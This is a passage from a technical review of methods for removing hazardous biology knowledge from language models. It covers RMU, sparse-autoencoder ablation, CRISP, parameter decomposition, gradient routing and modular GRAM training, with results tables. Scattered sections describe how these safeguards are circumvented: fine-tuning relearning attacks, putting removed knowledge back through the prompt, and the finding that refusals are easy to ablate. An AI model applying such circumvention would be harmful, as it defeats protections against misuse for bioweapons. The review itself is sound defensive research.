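where h_old and h_new are the model's internal states at one layer before and after the change, u is a fixed random direction and c is a large number. The first term replaces the model's state on hazardous text with a large, meaningless vector that later layers can't process. Training changes only three layers, and nobody has to find out where the knowledge is. In Zephyr-7B, RMU reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%, and general knowledge fell by only one point. But the model also lost much of its introductory virology, which Li and colleagues had wanted to keep.

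RMU probably leaves much of the knowledge in the weights. Li and colleagues recovered little of it with probes, but Farrell and colleagues cite later work that recovered a significant fraction by removing a single direction from the model's internal states. The large vector apparently masked the knowledge without destroying it.

### One feature and one question

Farrell and colleagues used the chat versions of Google's Gemma-2B and its successor, Gemma-2-2B. Gemma-2B answered 44% of the 1,273 biology questions correctly. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the 172 questions that it got right in all 24 possible orders of the four options.

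Some of these questions can still be answered without knowing biology. On 39 of the 172, the model picked the right option in every ordering of the options even when the researchers left out the question. The longest option is correct for 42% of questions in the full set, and options such as "All of the above" are usually correct when they appear. A method that removes only biology knowledge should leave answers that don't depend on it unchanged.

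For a detailed test, the researchers chose a feature in the middle of Gemma-2B that responds to text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. They paired it with a question about why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. The right answer, A, is that human activity exerts selective pressure.

With the feature set to zero, the model still gave A a probability above 99%, and lowering the value to −5 changed little. Between −10 and −15, the probability of A fell and that of C, a wrong answer, rose. By about −20, the model gave C more than 99%. Its answers to unrelated questions didn't get worse until the value was below −30. When the researchers did the same with random features that were active on this question, some had no effect and others did a lot of unrelated damage.

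The size of the push needed suggests why ablation failed. The feature's highest activation on a large sample of WMDP biology text was 10.9. If its effect on the answer is roughly linear, the model's preference for A without the feature was still equivalent to at least 10 units of activation. Other features, or information the autoencoder missed, must have supplied much of the evidence for A.

Gemma-2B became certain of a wrong answer, whereas a model that had simply lost this knowledge would be unsure. When the researchers reordered the options, it got 5 of the 24 orders right, close to the 6 expected from guessing. But the results varied widely with the feature and question, and in some cases the model got all 24 wrong. Independent guesses would do that only about one time in a thousand, so in those cases the intervention was probably steering the model away from the right answer.

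### Ten features compared with RMU

To remove more biology knowledge, Farrell and colleagues intervened on several features at once at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. They chose the features by discarding those that were active on more than 1% of Wikipedia tokens and ranking the rest by how often they were active on papers related to bioweapons. Whenever a chosen feature was active, they set its activation to a fixed negative value.

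Using 10 features raised the loss on ordinary web text less than using 20 or 50. For the same drop in biology accuracy, switching off features harmed answers on history, geography, computer science and human ageing more than RMU did, but seemed to raise the loss on web text less. Farrell and colleagues conclude that either the autoencoders or the interventions must improve a lot before this approach can compete with fine-tuning.

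The comparison also leaves out harmless biology. If a model could no longer use the idea of natural selection, which biology students need, the loss wouldn't show up in its answers to history and geography questions.

The researchers also tested whether the direction of the intervention matters. Whenever a chosen feature became active, they set a random other feature to a negative value instead. This removed much less biology knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, so the original directions mattered in that model. It worked just as well as the original intervention in Gemma-2B, apparently because the biology features served only to detect the topic and any large disturbance could spoil the answer. RMU may work similarly.

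### Intervening only on biology texts

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, reduced the side effects by looking at the whole text before intervening. A history question that mentions smallpox might briefly activate a virology feature, and Farrell's method would respond at that token. Muhamed and colleagues instead compute

ρ = (tokens on which any chosen feature is active) / (all tokens)

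and intervene only if ρ is above a threshold, which they set so that about 5% of ordinary Wikipedia passages exceed it. Suppose the threshold is 0.2. A 100-word question that activates the chosen features on 40 words triggers the intervention, and one that activates them on three words doesn't. When the intervention does trigger, it sets all the chosen features to a large negative value at every token.

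They tested this on the 522 WMDP biology questions that Gemma-2-2B originally got right in every order of the answer choices. They tuned each method to keep at least 99% of the model's accuracy on unrelated questions. Accuracy on the biology questions fell to 29.6% with their method, compared with 50.0% with RMU and 59.2% with Farrell's method.

Muhamed and colleagues call the method a guardrail, which is a more accurate name than unlearning. Like the filter that Li, Sun and Weng built to block mathematics and programming, it detects a topic and then disrupts the answer. The method also seems to block biology in general. In one version, the researchers chose 20 features just by searching an online catalogue of feature descriptions for "Biology", and the results still beat RMU. The unrelated questions covered the same subjects as Farrell's, so they couldn't show whether the model had lost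 ordinary biology. Among those subjects, accuracy fell only in human ageing, the closest to biology, by about two points.

The guardrail also slowed relearning when it was active during fine-tuning. The researchers trained the model on the biology test questions themselves, and its accuracy stayed near guessing for about six passes before recovering. This matters for models that customers fine-tune on a company's own servers, but not for models whose weights are public.

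### Training the features to stay inactive

In *CRISP* (2025), Ashuach, Arad and colleagues made the change permanent by training it into the weights. They selected features that are active much more often, and more strongly, on hazardous text than on harmless text from the same field. They then fine-tuned the model with small low-rank updates to keep these features inactive on hazardous text and leave the model's internal states on harmless text unchanged.

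They also measured what Farrell and Muhamed had left out. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, on school and college biology, and on general knowledge. The last column is a language model's rating, from 0 to 2, of how fluently the tested model writes about biology.

| Model | WMDP biology | School and college biology | General knowledge | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
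| After RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| After CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B, original | 55.3% | 55.3% | 46.3% | 1.07 |
| After RMU | 27.8% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 0.76 |
| After CRISP | 29.7% | 54.5% | 46.3% | 0.92 |

CRISP lowered Llama's score on ordinary biology by less than three points, compared with nine for RMU, and lowered Gemma's by less than one. Both methods made the models write less fluently about biology. The methods differed less on cybersecurity.

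This is the best evidence that features can help separate hazardous biology from the rest, but only weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. The autoencoder learned its features from the original model, so fine-tuning could satisfy the objective by moving the same information into directions the autoencoder doesn't detect. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that some information may remain spread through the network, and leave resistance to deliberate extraction for future work.

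### What the features miss

An autoencoder never rebuilds the stream perfectly, and *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) points out that changing features can't affect the part it leaves out. Any hazardous knowledge in that part therefore remains, whichever features are changed. Replacing h with ĥ would delete that part, but it would also make the model much worse at predicting text. When Farrell and colleagues did this in Gemma-2-2B without changing any feature, the loss on web text rose by 0.89, which means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the actual next tokens fell by about 59%.

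The features can also be a poor match for what a developer wants to remove. A larger dictionary may split one concept into several narrower features, so ablating one leaves the others. Unrelated concepts may also share a feature. Two of the features CRISP selected in Gemma had labels about flowers and financial crises, but the first also responded to text about viral replication and the second to text about poisoning and terrorism. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) describes the same problem in image generators, where related concepts often share autoencoder features and suppressing one concept harms others.

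Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, trace part of the problem to the training objective. An autoencoder earns more by rebuilding patterns that account for a lot of the variation in the activations. If concept j has energy Eⱼ (the average squared length of its contribution to the stream) and the autoencoder captures a share Cⱼ of it, the reconstruction loss is roughly

E₁(1 − C₁) + E₂(1 − C₂) + …

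Zehavi and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on facts about invented authors and chose some of those authors for removal. They took out the main patterns shared with other text, then measured the main patterns that remained for the chosen authors. The shared patterns had about 329 times as much energy, so capturing one more percent of them lowers the loss by 3.29 units, while capturing the author-specific patterns perfectly lowers it by only 1. Taking out the shared patterns first makes the gap look larger, but the researchers report that a random split of the same data gave a much smaller gap.

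They therefore added a training term that rewards features for responding similarly to different texts about one author and differently to other text. The five most selective features for an author were on average 1.9 times as active on text about that author as on other text in an ordinary autoencoder, and 24.5 times as active in the new one. Subtracting the selected features worked much better than with an ordinary autoencoder and achieved about as good a balance as RMU. But this method, too, filters activations while the model runs and leaves the knowledge in the weights.

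Even a feature that clearly represents one subject may control only how the model uses its knowledge of that subject. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports that suppressing a single French feature in Gemma 3 stopped the model from writing French, but the model could still understand French and its general reasoning was unaffected. If biology features work the same way, a model that fails to answer a question about a virus may still understand a paper about it. Safety refusals in chat models have also proved easy to ablate because refusing is a tendency that depends largely on one simple signal, whereas knowledge of biology consists of many facts that a model can use in many ways.

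### Splitting the weights into parts

Sparse autoencoders break up activations, while the knowledge is in the weights that produce them. *Parameter decomposition* breaks up the weights instead. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each part UᵢVᵢᵀ reads one direction, Vᵢ, from its input and writes one direction, Uᵢ, to its output. Δ is the remainder, so the parts and Δ always add up to the original matrix, W. Ablating a part means subtracting it from W, which changes the weights permanently.

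The method also uses ablation to find the parts. For each input, a second network predicts which parts the model needs, and training pushes that number down. The program then ablates the other parts, fully or partly, in the combination that changes the output most, and adjusts the parts to make that change small. This guards against redundancy like that in the toy network with two units.

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a small language model with 67 million parameters into parts, but their method only partly guarantees that the supposedly unneeded parts can be switched off safely. After a 20-step search for a harmful combination of these parts, the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the original's was 0.83, where 0 means identical. After 320 steps, it was 40.2. They also edited one part by hand to change how the model completes emoticons. The edit worked but had side effects,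 and ordinary low-rank fine-tuning did better, even though they had deliberately picked an easy example.

In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) used a version for removal that needs less compute. It decomposes only what the model uses on chosen inputs and leaves everything else in Δ. On those inputs, the method ablates Δ as harmfully as it can, so the parts have to produce the right output without it. On all other text, Δ stays in place, and training discourages the parts from being active.

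The researchers targeted two common Python completions, "np" after "import numpy as" and "pd" after "import pandas as". In a model about the size of GPT-2 Small, the method found 248 parts that process these lines. Some mattered for only one of the two completions, and ablating those erased that completion while barely changing predictions on other text, with a divergence below 0.01. Swapping the output directions of two pairs of parts made the model write "pd" for numpy and "np" for pandas. When the researchers ran the decomposition on the two lines alone, ablating the resulting parts did heavy damage on other text.

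Other researchers have also found memorised text fairly easy to cut out of the weights. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating a very small fraction of the parameters removed memorised sequences, and that only the largest ablations broke the model's general behaviour. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) presents a method that suppresses memorised text without specifying which text to remove. The method splits each weight matrix into directions according to how sharply the loss rises when the weights change. The theory is that sharp directions are used for many inputs and flat ones for few. But fact recall and arithmetic also depended on the flat directions to varying degrees, so the split doesn't isolate memorised text.

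Broader abilities are harder to separate. Vigouroux and Sharkey also decomposed Bushnaq's model to find the parts used for CSS, the language that sets the style of web pages, and found 1,638. They couldn't delete all of them because many were also active on other text. Ablating single parts specific to CSS made the model worse at CSS without changing its performance on other programming languages. Fu and colleagues' low-rank edits had the same difficulty with an even broader target, the ability to generate language. Accuracy on that task fell by only 22 points, while perplexity rose from 11 to 51.

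Vigouroux and Sharkey call their Python completions a relatively easy target and expect removing knowledge of the world to take much more work. They also warn that if a network has redundant mechanisms for a task and a few of them are enough to reproduce the output, the decomposition may leave the others in Δ, where ablation would miss them.

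## Training a network to keep biology in neurons marked for deletion

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition to find an ability after training has spread it through the network, but these methods can miss parts of it. Some researchers avoid the search by deciding before training where the ability will form. They mark a small share of the neurons, train the network to learn the unwanted subject mainly in those neurons, and delete them after training.

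This has worked well in small models. In the main experiment, deleting the marked neurons removed so much biology from a model trained on Wikipedia that it relearned the subject no faster than a model trained without the articles on biology, medicine and chemistry.

### Expand, route and ablate

Training changes each weight according to its gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in that weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply gradients by a mask that varies by text. A mask value of 1 leaves learning unchanged, 0 blocks it, and a negative value reverses it. The mask controls only which neurons learn from a given text, and all of them still take part in the model's predictions.

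Removing an ability this way takes three steps:

1. *Expand*: add new neurons to some of the layers.
2. *Route*: train the network from scratch. On the text to be forgotten, let the new neurons learn normally, and weaken or reverse learning in the original neurons of those layers.
3. *Ablate*: delete the new neurons, then fine-tune very briefly on other text to repair the damage.

Cloud and colleagues tested this on a 28-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The forget set was every story containing "tree", "forest" or "woodland", about a fifth of the training data. They added 64 neurons to each of the first five of the model's eight layers.

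Most words in a story about a tree have nothing to do with trees, so the strength of the mask depended on the word. In the original neurons of those five layers, the researchers multiplied the gradient by

m − 0.75 · (1 − m)

where m runs from 0, for words found only in the forget set, to 1, for words that are common in other stories too. For "tree", m was 0, so the original neurons received −0.75 times the usual gradient and learned to predict the word *worse*. For "bird", which is about four times as common in the forget set as elsewhere, m was 0.585 and the factor 0.27. For "water", the factor was 0.99.

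The researchers then hid some of the labels, so that part of the forget set counted as ordinary stories during training. Whenever labels were missing, gradient routing raised the loss on tree stories more than data filtering did, and more of the increase remained after retraining on 64 of those stories. When no labels were hidden, filtering held up best against retraining, and gradient routing did no better than the fine-tuning method RMU once the researchers accounted for the general damage from routing, which grew with the amount of text they routed.

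Deleting the extra neurons did almost no harm to a control model that had them but no routing, so routing had put something important there. That included some of the model's ordinary language ability. Given the start of a story about a big oak tree, a model trained without tree stories wrote fluently and turned the tree into a character called Bob who goes shopping for thread. The ablated model wrote sentences like "The happy friends ate the two ice cream in their good whistles," so its high loss on tree stories must have come partly from broken language.

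A larger test had the same problem. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens, including "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on papers related to bioweapons, but by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After 32 steps of fine-tuning on web text and 20 steps on two of the papers, the loss was still 0.18 above its original value on such papers, but only 0.03 above it on web text. This difference hardly changed when the researchers left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation, so the effect went beyond those words. However, the comparison with web text is uneven because two papers are very little material to relearn from.

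### Which text may change which parameters

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed Selective Gradient Masking, a less damaging version that applies the mask in a different place than the original did.

An MLP layer computes its neurons' activations a from the stream x and then writes the result back:

a = σ(W₁x), output = W₂a

The original method blocks the gradient at the activations a of the neurons that should not learn. This stops W₁ from changing, but W₂ can still change, because its gradient depends only on a and the error at the layer's output. The network therefore stores some of the unwanted biology in weights that ablation will not remove. The block also keeps the error signal from passing through those neurons to earlier layers, which distorts what those layers learn.

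Selective Gradient Masking computes every gradient normally. Just before the update, it zeroes the gradients of all parameters that must not be trained on the current text. It also marks attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer, whereas the original method used only some layers.

The training text falls into three groups, with different rules for each:

| Text | While the model predicts | Before the update | Marked parameters learn | Other parameters learn |
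|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All parameters active | Gradients of unmarked parameters set to zero | Yes | No |
| Unlabelled | All parameters active | No change | Yes | Yes |
| Labelled as other subjects | Marked parameters set to zero | No change | No | Yes |

The last rule limits collateral damage, including damage from spoofing. For part of training, the marked parameters are set to zero, so the final deletion puts the network in a state it was trained in.

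### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They took each article's label from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, using only the highest-scoring topic. Biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. Of the other articles, they treated a random 10% as labelled and the rest as unlabelled.

In each of the 16 layers, the researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology, which together make up about 2% of the layer's weights.

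They compared the result with two kinds of data filtering. The weak filter removed only the biology articles. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and Earth and the environment, which often contain some biology. They trained both filtered models for as many steps as the others, so these models' training included more text on the remaining subjects.

Before measuring the loss, the researchers added a number to each token's logit and trained these numbers on both biology and other text. If the model had only learned to give biology words extremely low probabilities, this correction would have removed much of the increase in loss. The biology loss stayed high after the correction, and the increase was spread over many tokens instead of coming from a few extreme ones.

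Losses are hard to compare, because going from 3 to 2 takes far more training than going from 10 to 9. Shilov and colleagues therefore trained ordinary models of four sizes and fitted the curve

loss = α · C^(−β)

where C is the amount of computation used in training. The curve converts any loss into the compute an ordinary model would need to reach it. The table shows how much *less* compute that is than the ordinary 254-million-parameter model used. A penalty of 99% means that an ordinary model would do equally well with 1% of the compute.

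| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Masking removed the most biology and kept more of the neighbouring sciences than the strict filter did. The weak filter kept far more of those sciences than either, so it may suit a developer who needs a model for medicine and can tolerate some leftover biology.

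Masking carried a 5% penalty in general knowledge compared with an ordinary model, although the paper gives 6% in other places. The filtered models learned general subjects better than the ordinary model because they used the saved training steps on those subjects. Compared with the weak filter, masking wasted about 14% of the compute. The original form of gradient routing was much less efficient, and its final losses were roughly those of the weakly filtered model a fifth of the way through training.

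The deletion caused only part of the 99% penalty on biology. Even before the deletion, the masked model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute, presumably because the labelled articles could change so few parameters. In a looser version, the researchers reserved 256 neurons per layer and also let biology articles change the vectors for individual tokens and the output weights of the MLP layers. That version learned biology much better, with a penalty of only 30% before the deletion, but the penalty rose to only 88% afterward, lower than with either filter.

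A developer who wants only the ablated model doesn't need the full model to be good at biology. But a developer who also wants to give trusted researchers a full model that is good at biology would have to accept that more biology remains after the deletion.

The researchers repeated the Wikipedia experiment with articles on the military and warfare and got similar results, so the method isn't specific to biology.

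### Relearning biology

To test whether the biology was really gone, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other articles. They counted the training steps each model needed to get its biology loss as low as the ordinary model's.

| Model | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model after RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
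| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 350 | 92 million |

The whole training set contained only about 137 million biology tokens, so the masked model had to be trained on two thirds of that amount before it caught up. RMU had left most of the knowledge in place, as it did in Deeb and Roger's experiments.

The masked model was slightly worse than the filtered ones on general subjects, and this weakness might also have slowed its relearning. To check this, the researchers compared it with earlier checkpoints of the filtered models that had the same general loss. The masked model still took about as many steps to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one. However, its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that the deletion had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

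This is better evidence of removal than the place-name experiment, because the comparison models were trained without those articles. Both filters still leave some biology in the model, since articles on other subjects mention it. Shilov and colleagues did not try deleting biology neurons located after ordinary training. That comparison would show directly how much a developer gains by choosing the neurons in advance.

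### Absorption and leakage

A classifier that gives each article one topic will miss a paragraph on viruses in an article about a hospital. The model then trains on that paragraph without masking, so the biology it learns there could end up anywhere in the network. Shilov and colleagues found that knowledge from such passages mostly ends up in the marked parameters anyway. Cloud and colleagues had predicted this effect and called it *absorption*.

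Their explanation is that training on the labelled text first builds useful features in the marked neurons. Those neurons are also active on similar unlabelled text, where they improve the model's predictions. This reduces the error, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same features.

The size of the third step is easy to calculate for a single word. The gradient at the correct word's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that word. If the marked neurons raise p from 0.1 to 0.8, the gradient shrinks from 0.9 to 0.2, so the rest of the network receives a much weaker signal to learn that word.

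Cloud and colleagues routed the token "California" to one dimension of the residual stream in a model with 303 million parameters. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed.

Absorption seems to require that the marked neurons stay active on unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues also tried a network with two MLPs in each layer, one for tree stories and one for everything else, with only one of them active at a time. Unlabelled tree stories went through the second MLP, which had to learn about trees by itself. Deleting the first MLP then removed nothing unless every tree story had a label.

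Shilov and colleagues measured how much of the unlabelled material escapes absorption, which they call *leakage*. They used children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove, so they could control exactly which text had labels. The model had 64 million parameters. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled.

After deleting the marked parameters, they compared the model's loss on Spanish with that of ordinary models trained on all the English and various small amounts of Spanish. An ordinary model would have needed only 965,000 Spanish tokens to reach the same loss. The leakage was therefore

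965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

With data filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from any Spanish that the filter misses. In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Leakage was higher in smaller models, the smallest of which had 8 million parameters, so it may be even lower in larger ones.

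A low leakage rate can still matter when there is a lot of text. If a much larger model trained on 10 billion unlabelled tokens about a dangerous subject, at a leakage rate of 0.7% it would learn as much as it would from ordinary training on 70 million tokens.

Shilov and colleagues also measured gradients in a model trained with perfect labels. They switched off all masking and measured how strongly new text would change each group of parameters, relative to the parameters' size. Spanish text would change the marked parameters much more than English text would, but both languages would change the unmarked parameters by nearly the same amount. If the model learned much Spanish from those updates to unmarked parameters, leakage would be far higher than 0.7%, so the researchers suspect that the direction of an update matters as well as its size.

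Nardo (2025), in *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, had already made absorption central to the case for the method. Nardo argued that when no masking is applied, a model can draw on the marked neurons whenever it needs dangerous information, so training doesn't push it to store a second copy elsewhere. A commenter on the post called this the main crux. The leakage figures support Nardo's argument, at least for a whole language in a small model. Spanish words rarely appear in English stories, which probably makes Spanish easier to concentrate in one set of neurons than virology, whose vocabulary overlaps with the rest of medicine.

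### When labels are good enough for filtering

Masking, like filtering, needs data that is labeled before training starts. Its advantage over filtering depends on how many labels are missing. Shilov and colleagues simulated classifiers of different quality on the Spanish stories and found that masking removed more Spanish than filtering unless the classifier caught every Spanish story. The advantage was especially large when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of them. But masking nearly always did worse than filtering on English.

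Shilov and colleagues cite the classifier in *Deep Ignorance*, which finds 98% of the dangerous documents, but more than half of the documents it flags are harmless. A developer who filters with it removes those harmless documents from the training data too. Masking lets the model train on all the flagged documents, although anything it learns in the marked parameters is still lost when they are deleted.

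A more precise filter might work better. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. Using medicine as the unwanted subject, they found that this removed as much medical ability as document filtering did while preserving more harmless knowledge. Their largest models needed 7,000 times as much compute to reach a given level of medical performance as they would have without filtering. They also found that filtering can work despite wrong labels if the training run is large enough.

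Shilov and colleagues expect the opposite trend for filtering. They cite research on data poisoning in which the number of bad examples needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew, which would mean a larger model needs a more accurate filter. The disagreement may arise because attackers design poisoned examples to have a strong effect, whereas text that a filter misses, such as a stray sentence about medicine, isn't designed that way. The Wikipedia comparison can't show which method is better, because both of its filters removed whole articles.

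Even with perfect labels, filtering can also fall short if the remaining text teaches the unwanted ability. Cloud and colleagues showed this with networks that compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then rebuild the images. A network trained only on the digits 5 to 9 produced codes from which a decoder could rebuild the digits 0 to 4 just as accurately. With gradient routing and a penalty on large codes, the half of the code reserved for 5 to 9 gave errors four times as large on 0 to 4. Much of this effect came from the penalty, since filtering combined with a similar penalty worked nearly as well. General biology may likewise teach a model a good deal about pathogens, and neither filtering nor gradient routing offers an obvious way to prevent this.

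These experiments didn't require anyone to work out what the marked neurons compute. Cloud and colleagues argue that developers don't need to understand a whole network if they can control where a few dangerous abilities form. Developers still need to choose what to label, how many neurons to reserve and how strongly to mask, and the original method was sensitive to all of these choices.

### What the small models leave open

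Shilov and colleagues' largest model was too small to give meaningful results on tests of dangerous knowledge such as WMDP, so they relied on loss. A high loss on Wikipedia's biology articles doesn't show that a model would fail to help with a dangerous experiment. Biology also makes up a much larger share of Wikipedia than weapons-related knowledge probably does of a normal training set, so the marked neurons have more labelled text to learn from. Researchers have since used gradient routing in models with up to 32 billion parameters, according to *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026).

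Both methods also have to be used from the start of training, so they can't help with a model that already exists. A developer who later discovers another dangerous subject would have to train the model again.

### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

Even after complete removal, a user can put the missing knowledge back. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model from which all knowledge of tigers has been removed. The model retains the concept of a cat, as well as the concepts of size and stripes, which it needs to recognise zebras. If a user describes a tiger as a big striped cat, the model can combine these concepts to answer questions about tigers. This would also work on a model that had never trained on anything about tigers, so a better unlearning method would not prevent it.

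Removing the underlying facts as well would damage the model's knowledge of zebras. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs, which is impossible once anyone can download the weights.

*Deep Ignorance* tested models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on filtered data, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that another language model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Shilov and colleagues expect a model with its biology neurons deleted to behave the same way, though they didn't test it.

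These questions were designed so that a person with no training in biology could answer them from the abstract. A model that can read the abstract could therefore score well without being able to plan an experiment. A one-sentence prompt may restore the concept of a tiger, but nobody has shown that a prompt can restore a virologist's working knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* also points out that someone who can find the right papers for the model could simply read them.

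A second defence, circuit breaking, can make the prompt less useful. It fine-tunes a model to scramble its internal states on hazardous text. Filtered models with this added defence often failed even when the prompt contained the answer. But every combination of defences failed against an attacker who first fine-tuned the model on hazardous text and then supplied the abstracts.

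## Removable modules in larger models and in reinforcement learning

Selective Gradient Masking gives a model one removable part for one subject. A developer may want finer control because customers have different needs. A vaccine laboratory needs virology and a security company needs to know how attacks work, but most customers need neither. With data filtering, the developer would have to train a separate model for each kind of customer.

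In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) instead use gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) to train a single model with a removable module for each subject. The developer can then ablate whichever modules a customer shouldn't have. AE Studio carried out the research in collaboration with Anthropic.

### How GRAM trains its modules

GRAM replaces each MLP layer with a sum:

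output = m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + mₙEₙ(h)

Here h is the layer's input and E₁ is the *core*, an MLP of ordinary size. Each other E is a small MLP for one special subject, typically a tenth as wide as the core. Each m is either 0 or 1, and m₁ is always 1. Setting any other m to 0 ablates the corresponding module, and the developer can also delete the module's weights.

Two probabilities control what learns from which text:

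| Text | Active parts | Core learns | Modules learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Core, plus one random module with probability p_cr | Always | The random module, if active |
| Special subject | Core and that subject's module | With probability p_as | That subject's module, always |

The core also learns from virology papers because a small module learns a subject better when the core picks up some of the features the module needs. This makes the subject harder to remove cleanly, and p_as sets the balance between better learning and cleaner removal. The other probability, p_cr, prepares the core to work both with and without a module.

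### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues compare every model with a baseline, an ordinary model of the same size trained on all the text. A model's *compute ratio* on a subject is the fraction of the baseline's training needed to match the model's loss on that subject.

Suppose the baseline trains for 20,000 steps, and its loss on virology papers is 2.6 after 10,000 steps and 2.4 at the end. A model with a loss of 2.6 then has a compute ratio of 0.5, meaning that it does as well as the baseline did halfway through training. To convert any loss into a number of steps s, the researchers fit the curve

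loss = A · (s + s₀)^(−α)

to about 100 measurements from the baseline's training. A model that beats the finished baseline gets a ratio above 1.

A ratio of 0.5 doesn't mean that half the knowledge is gone, because loss falls fastest early in training. The ratio also can't be compared directly with the penalties in the Wikipedia experiment. A 95% penalty there corresponds to a ratio of 0.05, but Shilov's group derived the penalty from models of several sizes, while this curve comes from a single size. Readers can still compare how close each method comes to filtering within the same study.

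### Switching story topics off

The first test used a 26-million-parameter model and two million children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics got modules, and the other 44 served as general text. For comparison, the researchers trained five models on filtered data. One saw only the general stories, and the other four each saw those stories plus one of the topics with modules.

GRAM's results were close to those of filtering on every measure. Its average compute ratio was 0.95 on retained topics and 0.77 on removed topics, compared with 0.96 and 0.78 for filtering. On general stories, GRAM scored 0.94 and filtering scored 0.96.

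For some topics, the model's predictions hardly depended on training with stories about that topic. With every module off, the ratio fell to 0.61 for stories about deadlines but only to 0.90 for stories about eras. Filtering gave nearly the same figures, 0.64 and 0.90, so the model must have learned from the 44 other topics most of what it needed to predict stories about eras.

The ablated model still wrote fluently, unlike the first gradient-routing model after it lost its tree neurons. Given a story in which a boy wakes to a strange whirring sound, the model with its alien module wrote about a small glowing alien in the yard. Without the module, it wrote about tiny robots working in the fields.

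On the same stories, raising p_as from 0 to 1 improved the score on retained topics from 0.88 to 1.04 but also raised the score on removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89. With p_cr at 0, the core scored 0.98 on general stories by itself but 0.87 when a module was on, because the modules had never trained on general text. With p_cr at 1, the core had always trained with a module on, and its score without one fell to 0.79. Intermediate values avoided both problems.

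### Four real subjects

The more realistic test used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each of four special subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. The general text included other scientific papers in the same format, so that a model without a module wouldn't do badly just because it hadn't been trained on any scientific papers.

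The researchers compared GRAM with filtering, MaxEnt and LoRA. MaxEnt is a form of post-hoc unlearning that trains a finished model to spread its predictions as evenly as possible over all tokens on the forget set, while training it normally on the retain set. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds small trainable updates to a frozen model, in the same BA form as the low-rank edits that Fu's group used. Here the frozen model had trained only on general text, and each special subject got its own update, or *adapter*.

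Roland and colleagues give these average compute ratios over five configurations, one with no special subject and four with one each:

| Method | General text | Retained subjects | Removed subjects | Removed subjects after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| LoRA | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

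The last column shows results for a simulated attacker who has about half a million tokens on each removed subject, or 1.3% of what the baseline trained on. The researchers fine-tuned each model on this text for up to 200 passes and took its best result. MaxEnt had the lowest ratio before this fine-tuning and by far the highest afterwards, so it had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. GRAM recovered a little more than filtering did, which suggests that some knowledge of the removed subjects had stayed in the core.

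GRAM probably did better than filtering on retained subjects partly because of its training schedule. The researchers trained GRAM on the special text three or four times as often as it occurred in the data, to compensate for a flaw in how their program combined gradients.

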